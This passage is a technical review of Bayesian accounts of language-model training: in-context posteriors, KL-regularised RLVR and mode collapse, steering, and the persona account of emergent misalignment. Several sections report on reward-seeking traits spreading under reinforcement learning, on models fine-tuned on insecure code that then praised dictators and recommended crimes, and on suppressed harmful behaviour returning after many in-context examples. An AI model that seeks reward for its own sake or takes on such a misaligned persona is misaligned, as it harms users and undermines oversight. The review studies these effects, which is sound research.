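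Dalal and colleagues tested five commercial pretrained models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the task with swaps. The models' forecasts correctly became more confident with more evidence, but their entropy errors were 0.55 to 1.07 bits, compared with about 0.01 for the small transformer. The comparison is unfair to the commercial models because the prompt told them only that the function was one-to-one, so they had no reason to share the researchers' prior that half of all functions are swaps. The researchers also had to estimate the forecasts from a few reported probabilities or from 20 samples.

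Li and colleagues partly allowed for an unknown prior by comparing pairs of histories that fit threshold rules equally well but differ in their support for an interval rule. Between the two histories in a pair, 14 checkpoints of open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters changed their log-odds by only 9–43% of the correct amount. Any Bayesian with a prior of at least 0.005 for interval rules would have made over 80% of the correct change, so a low prior for interval rules can't easily explain the weak response. A Bayesian that considered many other rules might still respond differently, and models trained on web text would presumably need to consider many more rules than these.

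Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to infer a pretrained model's prior from its answers. They drew functions from Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions with adjustable smoothness, and asked Qwen-3 models for the next value. The answers were most probable under priors for rough functions, but the method is biased towards those priors because their wider forecasts accommodate more answers. It gave a rough prior even when applied to an exact Bayesian predictor with a smooth one. Correcting for this bias reversed the result in some cases, though the models still seemed to expect functions that vary over short distances. Fine-tuning on smooth functions moved the implied prior towards them. The method compares single predicted values, so it can't show whether the models' uncertainty matches a posterior.

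### Posteriors over tasks and posteriors over weights

The posterior in these experiments is over tasks or hidden states, whereas a Bayesian treatment of training would need a posterior over the network's weights. It would start with a prior over all possible weight settings, reweight each setting by the probability it gives the training data, and average the reweighted forecasts. Ordinary gradient training ends with a single setting, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not claim a posterior over weights.

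A match between a network's predictions and the task posterior doesn't show how the weights were found, because the posterior predictive distribution minimises the log loss whatever the training method. The network would make the same Bayesian forecasts if random search had found the same weights.

Wurgaft and colleagues come closest to describing training itself as Bayesian, but evidence accumulates more slowly in their formula than under Bayes' rule. For a Bayesian comparing two fixed predictors, each training sequence would change the log odds by ΔL on average, so 100 times as much data would provide 100 times as much evidence. In their formula, evidence grows as N^(1−α), so with α = 0.5 it would provide only ten times as much. The weights on the two predictors also depend only on the training data, whereas a full Bayesian would update them again after reading the prompt.

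## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning reaches the posterior

The proof shows that the posterior maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty, but a real training run may end at a different distribution. Some of these failures are easy to detect when a program marks each answer right or wrong. In that case, the posterior gives correct answers more often than the starting model on every prompt, so it should solve at least as many problems in 256 tries, but some models trained with reinforcement learning solve fewer than their starting models.

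### The filtered model

In RLVR, a correct answer usually has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of 0. The tilted distribution then has a simple form:

odds of a correct answer = starting odds × e^(1/β)

If the starting model is right 10% of the time, the posterior is right 90% of the time at β = 0.23. If the starting model is right half the time, the posterior reaches 90% at β = 0.45. All correct answers have the same likelihood, so a correct proof that was three times as common as another before training is still three times as common in the posterior, whatever the value of β.

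As β falls towards zero, wrong answers disappear and the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model, which is the base model (or the fine-tuned model, if RLVR starts from one) conditioned on its output being correct. Dymetman (2026) proves this limit in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and shows why the KL penalty matters. The filtered model earns an average reward of 1, but so does a policy that always gives the same correct answer, so reward alone doesn't favour either. The KL penalty favours the filtered model because, among policies that are always right, it is the closest to the starting model.

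### When a network cannot represent the target

The filtered model is the best policy if the network can represent it, but often the network cannot. Dymetman illustrates that case with five possible outputs, of which the first three are correct. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so it is right half the time. The table compares four policies and gives each one's total variation distance from the filtered model.

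| Policy | Probabilities of the three correct outputs | Share correct | Distance from filtered model | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Faithful | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Lopsided | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.22 |
| Single answer | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.30 |

Each policy's score is its share of correct answers minus β times its KL divergence. The lopsided policy gains 0.05 in accuracy over the faithful one and adds 0.78 to the divergence, so it scores higher when β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. Below about 0.019, the single-answer policy scores higher than both. The filtered model scores highest of all four at these values of β. But if the network can represent only the other three, lowering β moves the best policy it can represent away from the filtered model, even though the target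 is moving towards it.

This is because reward training minimises the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's own outputs. At β = 0.05, the tilted distribution divides the odds of a wrong answer by e²⁰, or about 500 million, so every percentage point of wrong answers adds roughly 0.2 to the divergence. Leaving out correct answers adds much less. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, considers a target made of separate parts and a model that can reproduce only one of them. The reverse KL is then minus the logarithm of that part's share of the target, so it is lowest when the model reproduces the largest part. In Dymetman's example, always giving the most common correct output would produce a divergence of −log 0.44, or 0.82, about as much as four or five percentage points of wrong answers would add.

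Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it heavily penalises a model for omitting a correct answer but penalises wrong answers much less. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the starting model assigns about equal probability to two correct outputs and one wrong one. The forward KL from the filtered model to this starting model is 0.42, even though the starting model is wrong about a third of the time. It is 0.57 for a model that is right 90% of the time but favours one correct output by eight to one, so minimising forward KL would favour the less accurate model.

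Reverse KL does not always cause collapse. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward whose optimum is exactly a mixture with two peaks. If a network can represent this mixture, it minimises the reverse KL by keeping both peaks.

### Collapse in a model small enough to calculate

Dymetman also trained a model on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The starting model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The trained model predicts its last token from the middle one alone, so it cannot copy the first token or represent the filtered model.

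At β = 0.2, the trained model produced 000, 111 or 222 97% of the time. At β = 0.1, it produced 000 alone 97% of the time, although the filtered model gives about half its probability to the six correct sequences with a different middle token. At very small β, the trained model's distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, but a model of the same kind could have reached about 0.37.

The alternatives to the collapsed model are much less accurate. The model that minimises the forward KL from the filtered model is right only 39% of the time, barely more often than the starting model. No model of this kind can be both accurate and varied in the right proportions, so a developer who needs correct answers might reasonably choose the collapsed model.

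When Dymetman let the last token depend on both earlier ones, the network could represent the filtered model, but training at small β still collapsed, so a limited network isn't the only cause. The early gradient pushed so strongly towards accuracy that the model settled on very few answers before it could approach the target. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests that developers should lower β gradually.

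### Targets that are already narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings specify a target with little diversity, so even training that reaches the optimum will collapse. One reason is that small differences in reward become large differences in probability when β is small. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The other reason is that answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the starting model. If the starting model gives one good answer 100 times as often as another with the same reward, the posterior keeps that ratio however low β is.

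The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives every answer a positive probability if the starting model does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) infers from this formula that the penalty prevents collapse, but an answer with a probability of one in a billion will practically never appear.

The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. Dymetman, Kruszewski and colleagues think the filtered model is a good target and want to approximate it better. GX-Chen and colleagues change the target with a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, which raises the rewards of rare good answers until they are as probable as common ones. For an answer 100 times rarer than another, the required bonus is β log 100, which is 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.005 at β = 0.001. In tests on language and chemistry models, the method increased diversity with no loss of quality. It also removes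 the prior's influence among good answers, so its target is no longer the starting model conditioned on being correct.

Right-or-wrong rewards make it possible to tell the diagnoses apart, because the posterior then keeps the starting model's ratios among correct answers and raises the probability of each one. A narrow target can explain why rare solutions stay rare relative to common ones. It cannot explain why a trained model, given many tries at each problem, solves fewer problems than its starting model, so that loss must come from the approximation. With graded rewards, such as the scores in RLHF, the target itself can eliminate good answers that score slightly lower, so GX-Chen and colleagues' argument is stronger there.

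They also warn against assuming that a forward-KL penalty would preserve variety. Penalising the forward KL from the starting model is different from minimising the forward KL from the filtered model. It changes the target to

π(x) = β π₀(x) / ( c − r(x) )

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Correct answers again keep their starting ratios. If the starting model is right half the time and β = 0.1, this target is wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.005% under the usual penalty. It is gentler on wrong answers but does nothing extra for rare correct ones.

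### A test on Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested several divergences on mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to write such proofs, on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. They measured accuracy, the average chance that a single try succeeds, and coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct proof in 256 tries.

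Their method uses a number α to move between forward KL at α = 0 and reverse KL as α approaches 1. Apart from a cap on very large values, the reward for an answer is

( p(x) / π(x) )^(1−α) − 1

where p is the filtered model and π is the model in training. Wrong answers always get −1. At α = 0, a correct answer that the model gives five times too rarely gets 4, and one that it gives five times too often gets −0.8, so training moves towards the right proportions. At α = 0.999, both get almost exactly 0, so the reward only separates right from wrong.

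For comparison, they also used GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

| Training | Accuracy in one try | Coverage in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Forward KL (α = 0) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
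| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| Near reverse KL (α = 0.999) | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Training without a penalty raised accuracy by almost 15 points but reduced coverage by 5.5 points, a net loss of 11 problems. The starting model had already caught up with the trained one by 16 tries per problem. Training also made the proofs more alike. On one problem the researchers examined, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. Methods closer to forward KL kept more variety but gained less accuracy.

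The overall trade-off is clear, but the test is too small to rank methods that score similarly. Each problem counts for half a percentage point of coverage, so the two-point gain over the starting model at α = 0.25 amounts to only four problems. Coverage also fell from 86.0% at α = 0.96 to 81.5% at α = 0.97, a drop that seems too large for such a small change in α to explain. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from one model and one kind of task.

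The figures show more clearly that training fell short of the posterior. At β = 0.1, the likelihood ratio is about 22,000, so a problem that the starting model solves once in 256 tries should be solved 99% of the time after training. The starting model solves 86.5% of the test problems within 256 tries, so the exact posterior would solve roughly that many on the first try. The trained model solved 60.7%. Forward KL did little better, with 61.8%, though its target, the filtered model, is right every time. Training lasted only 200 steps and the test problems were new to the model, which probably accounts for much of the gap. But the gap means that these runs preserved coverage partly by staying close to the starting model, rather than by coming close to their targets.

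The experiment also does not show why the divergence matters. A network with limited capacity may have a different optimum for each divergence, or training may follow a different path. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training to find out. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the path would be at least partly responsible.

### Other ways to match a distribution

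Forward KL is hard to minimise because it requires samples from the target. One solution is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers sample answers from the starting model, keep the correct ones and train on them with ordinary log loss. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this minimises the forward KL from the filtered model. However, it wastes many samples on hard problems, and the model can memorise the fixed set of correct answers.

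*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) examines when weighted training on a fixed set of answers sampled from the reference model can replace reinforcement learning. The weights must define the same target that reinforcement learning has. To match the posterior at β = 1, a correct answer needs e (about 2.7) times the weight of a wrong one. Discarding all the wrong answers instead gives the filtered model, which is the target as β approaches 0.

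Other methods published in 2026 sample from the model during training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) replaces the full target with one defined over each group of sampled answers. Its loss is the ordinary GRPO loss plus a penalty for the squared difference between the model's distribution and this group target. Using the group target avoids sampling from the full one, but an answer that never appears in a group gets no direct support, so the method seems better suited to preventing collapse than to reversing it.

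*MaD-RL* (2026) covers tasks whose correct distribution is known, so developers can check whether training succeeded by comparing how often the model gives each answer with the target distribution. The paper derives separate rewards from forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. Real proofs and programs rarely come with a known target distribution, which makes training on them much harder to check.

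*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's probability of producing that outcome. The outcomes' probabilities then become proportional to their rewards, so two equally good answers become equally likely even if one started out more likely. Like the method of GX-Chen and colleagues, this deliberately discards the prior's relative probabilities. Adding a KL penalty partly restores them.

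### Whether RLVR narrows what models can do

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the loss of coverage seen on Lean a frequent effect of RLVR, often accompanied by the loss of skills that the model had before. Dymetman cites several other studies in which accuracy on a single try rose while coverage over many tries fell, sometimes below the starting model's.

Some evidence points the other way. In the Lean test, GRPO with a strong penalty kept coverage intact. A version of GRPO that trains directly for success over several tries also kept coverage, at 87.5%, although its accuracy hardly rose. ReMax, another algorithm trained without a KL penalty, reached 69.5% accuracy and 84.5% coverage, nearly matching GRPO on accuracy while losing fewer problems. Dymetman also reports that Li, Zhou and colleagues improved both measures by using forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon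 divergence. This is surprising if a forward-KL penalty keeps the same ratios among correct answers, and suggests that the penalty helps by changing the course of training as well as its target.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that RLVR reweights abilities the starting model already has and does not create fundamentally new ones. This is too strong a conclusion to draw from 200 training steps on one fairly small model. Reweighting can also have a very large effect. If the starting model finds a certain proof once in a million tries, the posterior odds of that proof at β = 0.05 are about 485 to 1, so it becomes the usual answer. A single round of sampling would probably miss the proof, but training in stages might make its intermediate steps common first. The theorem rules out only answers with a prior probability of exactly zero, and ordinary language models give every answer some probability.

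### Training without a KL penalty

The runs that lost the most coverage had no KL penalty, so their target was not a posterior. In such training, the final policy depends on the initial policy and the path the updates took.

Something of the Bayesian reading survives for one idealised kind of training. Suppose that each step multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(ηr), where η is the step size, and then renormalises. After n steps, the model is

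πₙ(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp( nη r(x) )

This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(nη). As n grows, the model passes through the posteriors in order, so stopping earlier has the same effect as a stronger penalty. With right-or-wrong rewards, the model approaches the filtered model and never loses coverage.

Ordinary gradient steps behave differently. Suppose a model has one adjustable score per answer, two correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a 0.6 chance of being wrong. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.4. The gradient for each score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and that average, which gives 0.18 for the more common correct answer and 0.06 for the rarer one. The more common answer's score therefore rises more, and the ratio between the two probabilities grows beyond three to one.

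Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates such rich-get-richer effects. Sampling adds to the problem because small groups of answers often miss rare ones. Kruszewski and colleagues' GRPO runs sampled four answers per problem, so a group had a 96% chance of missing an answer whose probability was 1%. That probability can catch up when the answer does appear, but it may drift towards zero before then.

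*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising average reward causes collapse, and that weak exploration or a weak penalty doesn't fully explain it. The idealised update supports this when answers have unequal rewards, since any lasting advantage compounds with each step. When rewards are exactly equal, the update preserves the ratios between the answers' probabilities, so collapse among equally rewarded correct answers must have another cause, such as ordinary gradients or chance.

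### Sampling from the posterior without training

If a checker is available when the model is in use, it is possible to sample from the posterior without training. Rejection sampling draws answers from the starting model until one is correct, and that answer is an exact sample from the filtered model. This takes 1/A tries on average, where A is the starting model's chance of being right, or 200 tries if A is 0.5%. Sampling from the tilted distribution at a larger β also requires accepting each wrong answer with probability e^(−1/β).

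In the Lean test, rejection sampling from the starting model solves 86.5% of the problems within 256 tries, while the model trained with GRPO solves 81.0%. The trained model is still the better choice when only a few tries are possible or there is no checker. RLVR therefore reduces the number of tries needed per solution, in this case by giving up solutions to some of the hardest problems.

Graded rewards require other methods. One is to draw a batch of answers, weight each by exp(r/β), and pick one with probability proportional to its weight. The result approaches an exact sample from the posterior as the batch grows, but a small batch may contain no good answers.

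Markov chain Monte Carlo keeps a current answer and repeatedly proposes a replacement. If the proposals come from the starting model, the rule is to accept a new answer with reward r′ with probability

min( 1, exp( (r′ − r)/β ) )

where r is the current answer's reward. Better answers always replace worse ones, and worse ones sometimes replace better ones, in just the proportions that make the long-run frequencies match the posterior. Proposing whole new answers is as wasteful as rejection sampling when good ones are rare. A cheaper proposal keeps the beginning of the current answer and rewrites the rest, so that a promising first half isn't lost. The chain may then take a long time to move between very different solutions. The particle method that Hwang and colleagues used for agents also reuses partial attempts.

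Training and sampling can also be combined. Answers from a trained model can stand in for answers from the starting model if each answer's weight includes the ratio of its probability under the starting model to its probability under the trained model. This correction can fail when the trained model has collapsed onto a narrow set of answers. If a solution makes up 10% of the posterior but the trained model gives it once in a million tries, a sample of 1,000 answers will almost certainly miss it, and reweighting can't restore an answer that isn't in the sample.

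### Why reward grows with the square root of the divergence

The tilted distributions reproduce the square-root pattern from Bai and colleagues' experiments when rewards are normally distributed. When the tilt is weak, they approximately reproduce it for any bounded reward.

Let λ = 1/β, and let V be the variance of the reward under the starting model. As Dymetman notes, average reward under the tilted distribution rises with λ at a rate equal to the reward's variance. The divergence rises at λ times that rate. While λ is small, the variance stays close to V, so

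gain ≈ λV and KL ≈ λ²V/2

Eliminating λ gives

gain ≈ √( 2 · V · KL )

A starting model that is right half the time has V = 0.25. At a divergence of 0.02, the formula gives a gain of 0.10, which is correct to two decimal places. At 0.37 it gives 0.43, but the true gain is 0.40. At 0.69 it gives 0.59, but the gain cannot exceed 0.50 because accuracy has already reached 100%.

The formula describes optimal policies, not the policies a training run passes through. Each tilted distribution has the smallest possible divergence for its average reward. If average reward is plotted against divergence, a training run can therefore only lie on or below the curve of optimal policies.

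The beginning of almost any smooth training path would also show a square root. Suppose training changes the log probability of each text by a small amount t × s(x), where s describes the direction of change. The divergence is then about t² Var(s)/2, and the gain is t times the covariance of s and r. Together these give

gain ≈ ρ √( 2 · V · KL )

where ρ is the correlation between s and r under the starting model. Tilting changes log probabilities in proportion to reward, so it has ρ = 1. A run with ρ = 0.5 would gain half as much at the same divergence and still trace a square root.

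The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence that training follows the posteriors. Its steepness is more informative, and one can check it by measuring the variance of the starting model's rewards. The square-root approximation fails far from the starting model for every kind of path, so if the curve still follows a square root at large divergences, something else must explain it, such as roughly normal rewards.

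### How traits spread during training

The theorem about reward training describes only the end point, but researchers have started to study directly how models change during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait could be a style of reasoning or a tendency to seek reward for its own sake.

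Measurements of traits could test a prediction of the theorem. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a prompt mention how a grader will mark them, and these answers are correct 80% of the time, while the others are correct 50% of the time. If only the correct answers are kept, 0.08/(0.08 + 0.45), or 15%, of them will have this trait. If 60% of answers have it after training, filtering on that prompt cannot be the reason.

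A trait could spread much further if it affects many tasks at once. If it is a fixed disposition, either present on every problem or absent from all of them, each correct answer multiplies its odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Ten correct answers on separate problems multiply its odds by about 110, and after about 30, a disposition with a prior probability of one in a million becomes more likely than not. The theorem applies to each prompt separately, so it does not imply this effect, but shared weights could link the prompts in a similar way.

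The forum post *Physics of RL* studies a similar effect in a toy model and suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. With enough diversity, reward-seeking dominates after training even when it is very rare at the start. Training diversity and the initial frequency of reward-seeking trade off along a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. Under the simple Bayesian calculation, the number of problems needed for reward-seeking to dominate would grow only with the logarithm of its initial rarity, which would give a curve on the same plot. Experiments that vary both quantities in real networks could show which pattern fits them better.

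## Learning curves that treat post-training as a prior and examples as evidence

As examples accumulate in a prompt, a model's behaviour often changes slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. The forecasts of a Bayesian comparing two tasks would change in the same way, so researchers have fitted Bayesian formulas to these learning curves, describing each behaviour by a prior and a likelihood. If post-training lowers only the prior, a suppressed behaviour can return once the prompt contains enough evidence for it.

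### Deriving the curve

Suppose task m has prior probability ρ_m and gives each example in the prompt a probability P_m. If the examples are independent once the task is known, n of them together have probability P_mⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of task m is proportional to ρ_m P_mⁿ. The forecast for the next example is the average of the P_m under these weights:

P(next | n examples) = Σ ρ_m P_mⁿ⁺¹ / Σ ρ_m P_mⁿ

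The forecasts in the earlier example with two sources follow this formula.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula by assuming that all the examples in a prompt are identical. It also multiplies n by a fitted constant K, because a long example may provide more evidence than a short one.

With two tasks, the formula is a logistic curve, the standard S-shape. The log odds of the first task are

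log(ρ₁/ρ₂) + K n log(P₁/P₂)

and the forecast rises from near P₂ towards P₁ as these odds grow. Changing the prior moves the curve left or right. Changing the likelihoods alters how steep it is and where it levels off. If post-training changed only the prior, it would delay a behaviour without lowering the level the behaviour eventually reaches.

Suppose post-training cuts a behaviour's prior from 0.1 to 0.001, and each example is four times as likely under that behaviour as under the alternative. The odds against the behaviour rise from 9:1 to 999:1. With the original prior, two examples make the behaviour more likely than the alternative, because they multiply the odds in its favour by 16. With the reduced prior, it takes five examples, which multiply the odds by 1,024. A hundredfold cut in the prior therefore adds only about three to the number of examples needed. Even a prior of one in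 ten million would require only 12 examples.

Weakening the evidence is more effective. With the prior still at 0.1, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would require 13 examples, and with a ratio of 1 no number would be enough. So if post-training mostly changes priors rather than likelihood ratios, long runs of examples can restore behaviour that it suppressed.

### Fits to small and released models

Arora and colleagues first trained small transformers on GINC, the synthetic dataset from Xie and colleagues, then tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They compared the Bayesian formula with two power laws and a curve that is logistic in log n. The table gives the typical error of each fit as a fraction of the average probability.

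| Formula | Small models, whole curve | Small models, predicted from first 5% | Released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic in log n | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

All four formulas describe complete curves about equally well, though on the released models the logistic formula was slightly but significantly better than the Bayesian one. The Bayesian formula was best at the harder test of predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, but this advantage depended on a simplification that forces many of the likelihoods to be equal. When Arora and colleagues fitted every likelihood separately, the Bayesian formula's error on this test was 0.182, the worst of all.

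They then fine-tuned the small transformers on text from only one of the five hidden Markov models. With enough of this data, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that source, though larger networks needed more data. Fine-tuning also lowered the fitted likelihoods for the other four sources. DPO lowered the fitted likelihoods even for the favoured source, and all four formulas fitted worse after DPO. Post-training therefore changed the likelihoods as well as the prior in these networks.

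Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a released model, Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had lower fitted priors for harmful answers and for three undesirable personality traits, but with enough examples the posterior still approached its maximum. They conclude that instruction tuning changes the prior over tasks and leaves knowledge of the tasks intact. The conclusion fits this pair of models, but they suggest it may hold only because instruction tuning used much less computation than pretraining. Heavier post-training might well reduce the likelihoods too, as it did in the small transformers.

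### Steering as a change in the prior odds

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, multiplied by a chosen strength m. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering and examples as two influences on the same quantity:

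log odds of the behaviour = b + a·m + γ N^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering and N is the number of examples. The constants γ and α determine how quickly evidence accumulates.

Their argument for treating steering as a change in the prior assumes that the log odds are a linear function of the activations. Adding a fixed vector then changes the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. When α is above zero, evidence accumulates more slowly than under Bayes' rule, as it does in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for training, so both formulas are only loosely Bayesian.

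The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

N* = ( −(b + a·m) / γ )^(1/(1−α))

For example, with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the switch comes at 36 examples without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers it to 16, and steering that adds 4 lowers it to 4. The change can look sudden because the probability rises from 12% to 88% as the log odds go from −2 to 2.

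A low prior is harder to overcome when evidence accumulates more slowly. In the earlier example with a likelihood ratio of 4, cutting the prior from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the number of examples needed from 2 to 5. With γ set to log 4 and α to 0.5, the same cut raises it from 3 to 25.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using yes-or-no questions about five traits, including narcissism and moral nihilism. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and fitted the four constants separately for each trait. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. Predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation for probabilities was also 0.97 or higher for similar-sized Qwen and Gemma models and for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It fell to 0.87 for traits that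 the model already tended to show.

These correlations are easier to achieve than they sound, because most of the omitted strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and the probabilities had long flat stretches near 1, which are easy to predict. The switching points are a better test because they depend on where the curve is steep.

The formula also does not hold at large steering strengths, where the model's answers approached chance even when the prompt contained many examples. Steering had no clear effect on one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

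### What a fitted prior measures

Researchers in these studies infer the prior from the same learning curve it is supposed to explain. GINC allows a partial check because its five sources are equally common, so the true prior is uniform. Arora and colleagues recovered noisy but roughly uniform priors. But the fitted priors came closer to uniform when the examples were longer, although the true prior was the same. A fitted prior can therefore reflect the format of the examples as well as what the model learned in training.

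The shape of the curve is weak evidence about mechanism. Bigelow and colleagues' formula is an ordinary logistic regression on steering strength and a power of the number of examples. Any network that adds these two influences before converting the output to a probability would produce the same curve, whether or not it represents a posterior. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because non-Bayesian formulas fit equally well.

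Calling steering a change in the prior is partly a convention, because doubling the prior odds has the same effect as adding evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. The testable claim is that a given amount of steering shifts the log odds equally at every prompt length, and the data support it over a moderate range of steering strengths.

Fitting the formula can also suggest that the prior has changed when it hasn't. Li and colleagues found that a new training objective can make a small transformer's predictions sharper without changing its implied prior. If sharpening doubles log odds of b + γN, they become 2b + 2γN. A fit to this curve would suggest a more extreme prior and faster learning, even though the switch still comes at the same number of examples. Li and colleagues could distinguish sharpening from a change in the prior because they knew the exact posterior. They also found that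 further training, whether on new data or with a new objective, didn't change how the transformers decided when to consider a wider class of rules.

One could test the method on released models by fitting a behaviour's prior on one set of examples, then using it to predict the learning curve for another. If the prior is a property of the model, it should predict the second curve too.

### Fine-tuning data as evidence about a character

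Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the same idea to training itself in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their formal statement, each training example is evidence about the Assistant, and characters who would have given the response in that example gain weight. The resulting posterior over characters then serves as the prior when the model reads a prompt. Like the earlier idea that RLHF conditions a predictor, this is a claim about how training generalises, and no theorem guarantees it.

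The main evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming.

Suppose a malicious character has prior odds of 1 to 999 against a well-meaning one, and writes insecure code unasked 50% of the time, while the well-meaning one does so 5% of the time. Each insecure program has a likelihood ratio of 10, so three bring the odds to about even. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it and the ratio would be close to 1. Consistent with this, Betley and colleagues also found that most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when the prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

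However, the simple calculation predicts far too strong an effect. After 6,000 such examples, a malicious character would be all but certain, yet Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers only 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set. Some characters may write insecure code but be otherwise harmless. The examples would be equally likely to come from these characters as from malicious ones, so the relative weights of the two would stay at their prior values. But nobody has measured those values independently, and the account could fit almost any rate if the prior can be chosen freely. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the Bayesian model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

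### Experiments on the character account

Some of the best support comes from the networks' internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after harmful fine-tuning. The same pattern responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it increased misaligned behaviour, and weakening it reduced that behaviour. This suggests that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already represents, but it doesn't show that the weight given to each character changes by Bayes' rule.

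Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared the evidence account with the rival view that broad misbehaviour is a by-product of optimisation. Nadaf located directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being fine-tuned on, so the experiment did not isolate what makes the behaviour spread.

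Two of Nadaf's other results favour the evidence account. Spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over four fields caused more general misbehaviour than the control comparisons could explain. Bad advice in four fields is better evidence of bad character than bad advice in one, which might come from ignorance of that field. The first training step on insecure code also favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. But after training, the models trained on the educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time and those trained on the insecure code 1.8–5.2%, the opposite of the order the evidence account predicts.

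Developers can prevent this spread with inoculation prompting, which means explicitly asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts. Marks and colleagues explain that the behaviour is no longer evidence of bad character when the model is obeying a request. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea in terms of rewards, using the log ratio of target to starting probability. If training must raise a response's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, its log probability has to rise by 4.5, but if the request has already raised the probability to 0.5, the log probability has to rise by only 0.6.

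Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, explain the same gap without inference about character. They say the request reduces the pressure on the model to express the trait in general. In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that requests that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training left less of it afterwards. Both explanations predict this, so the method's success doesn't favour the Bayesian one.

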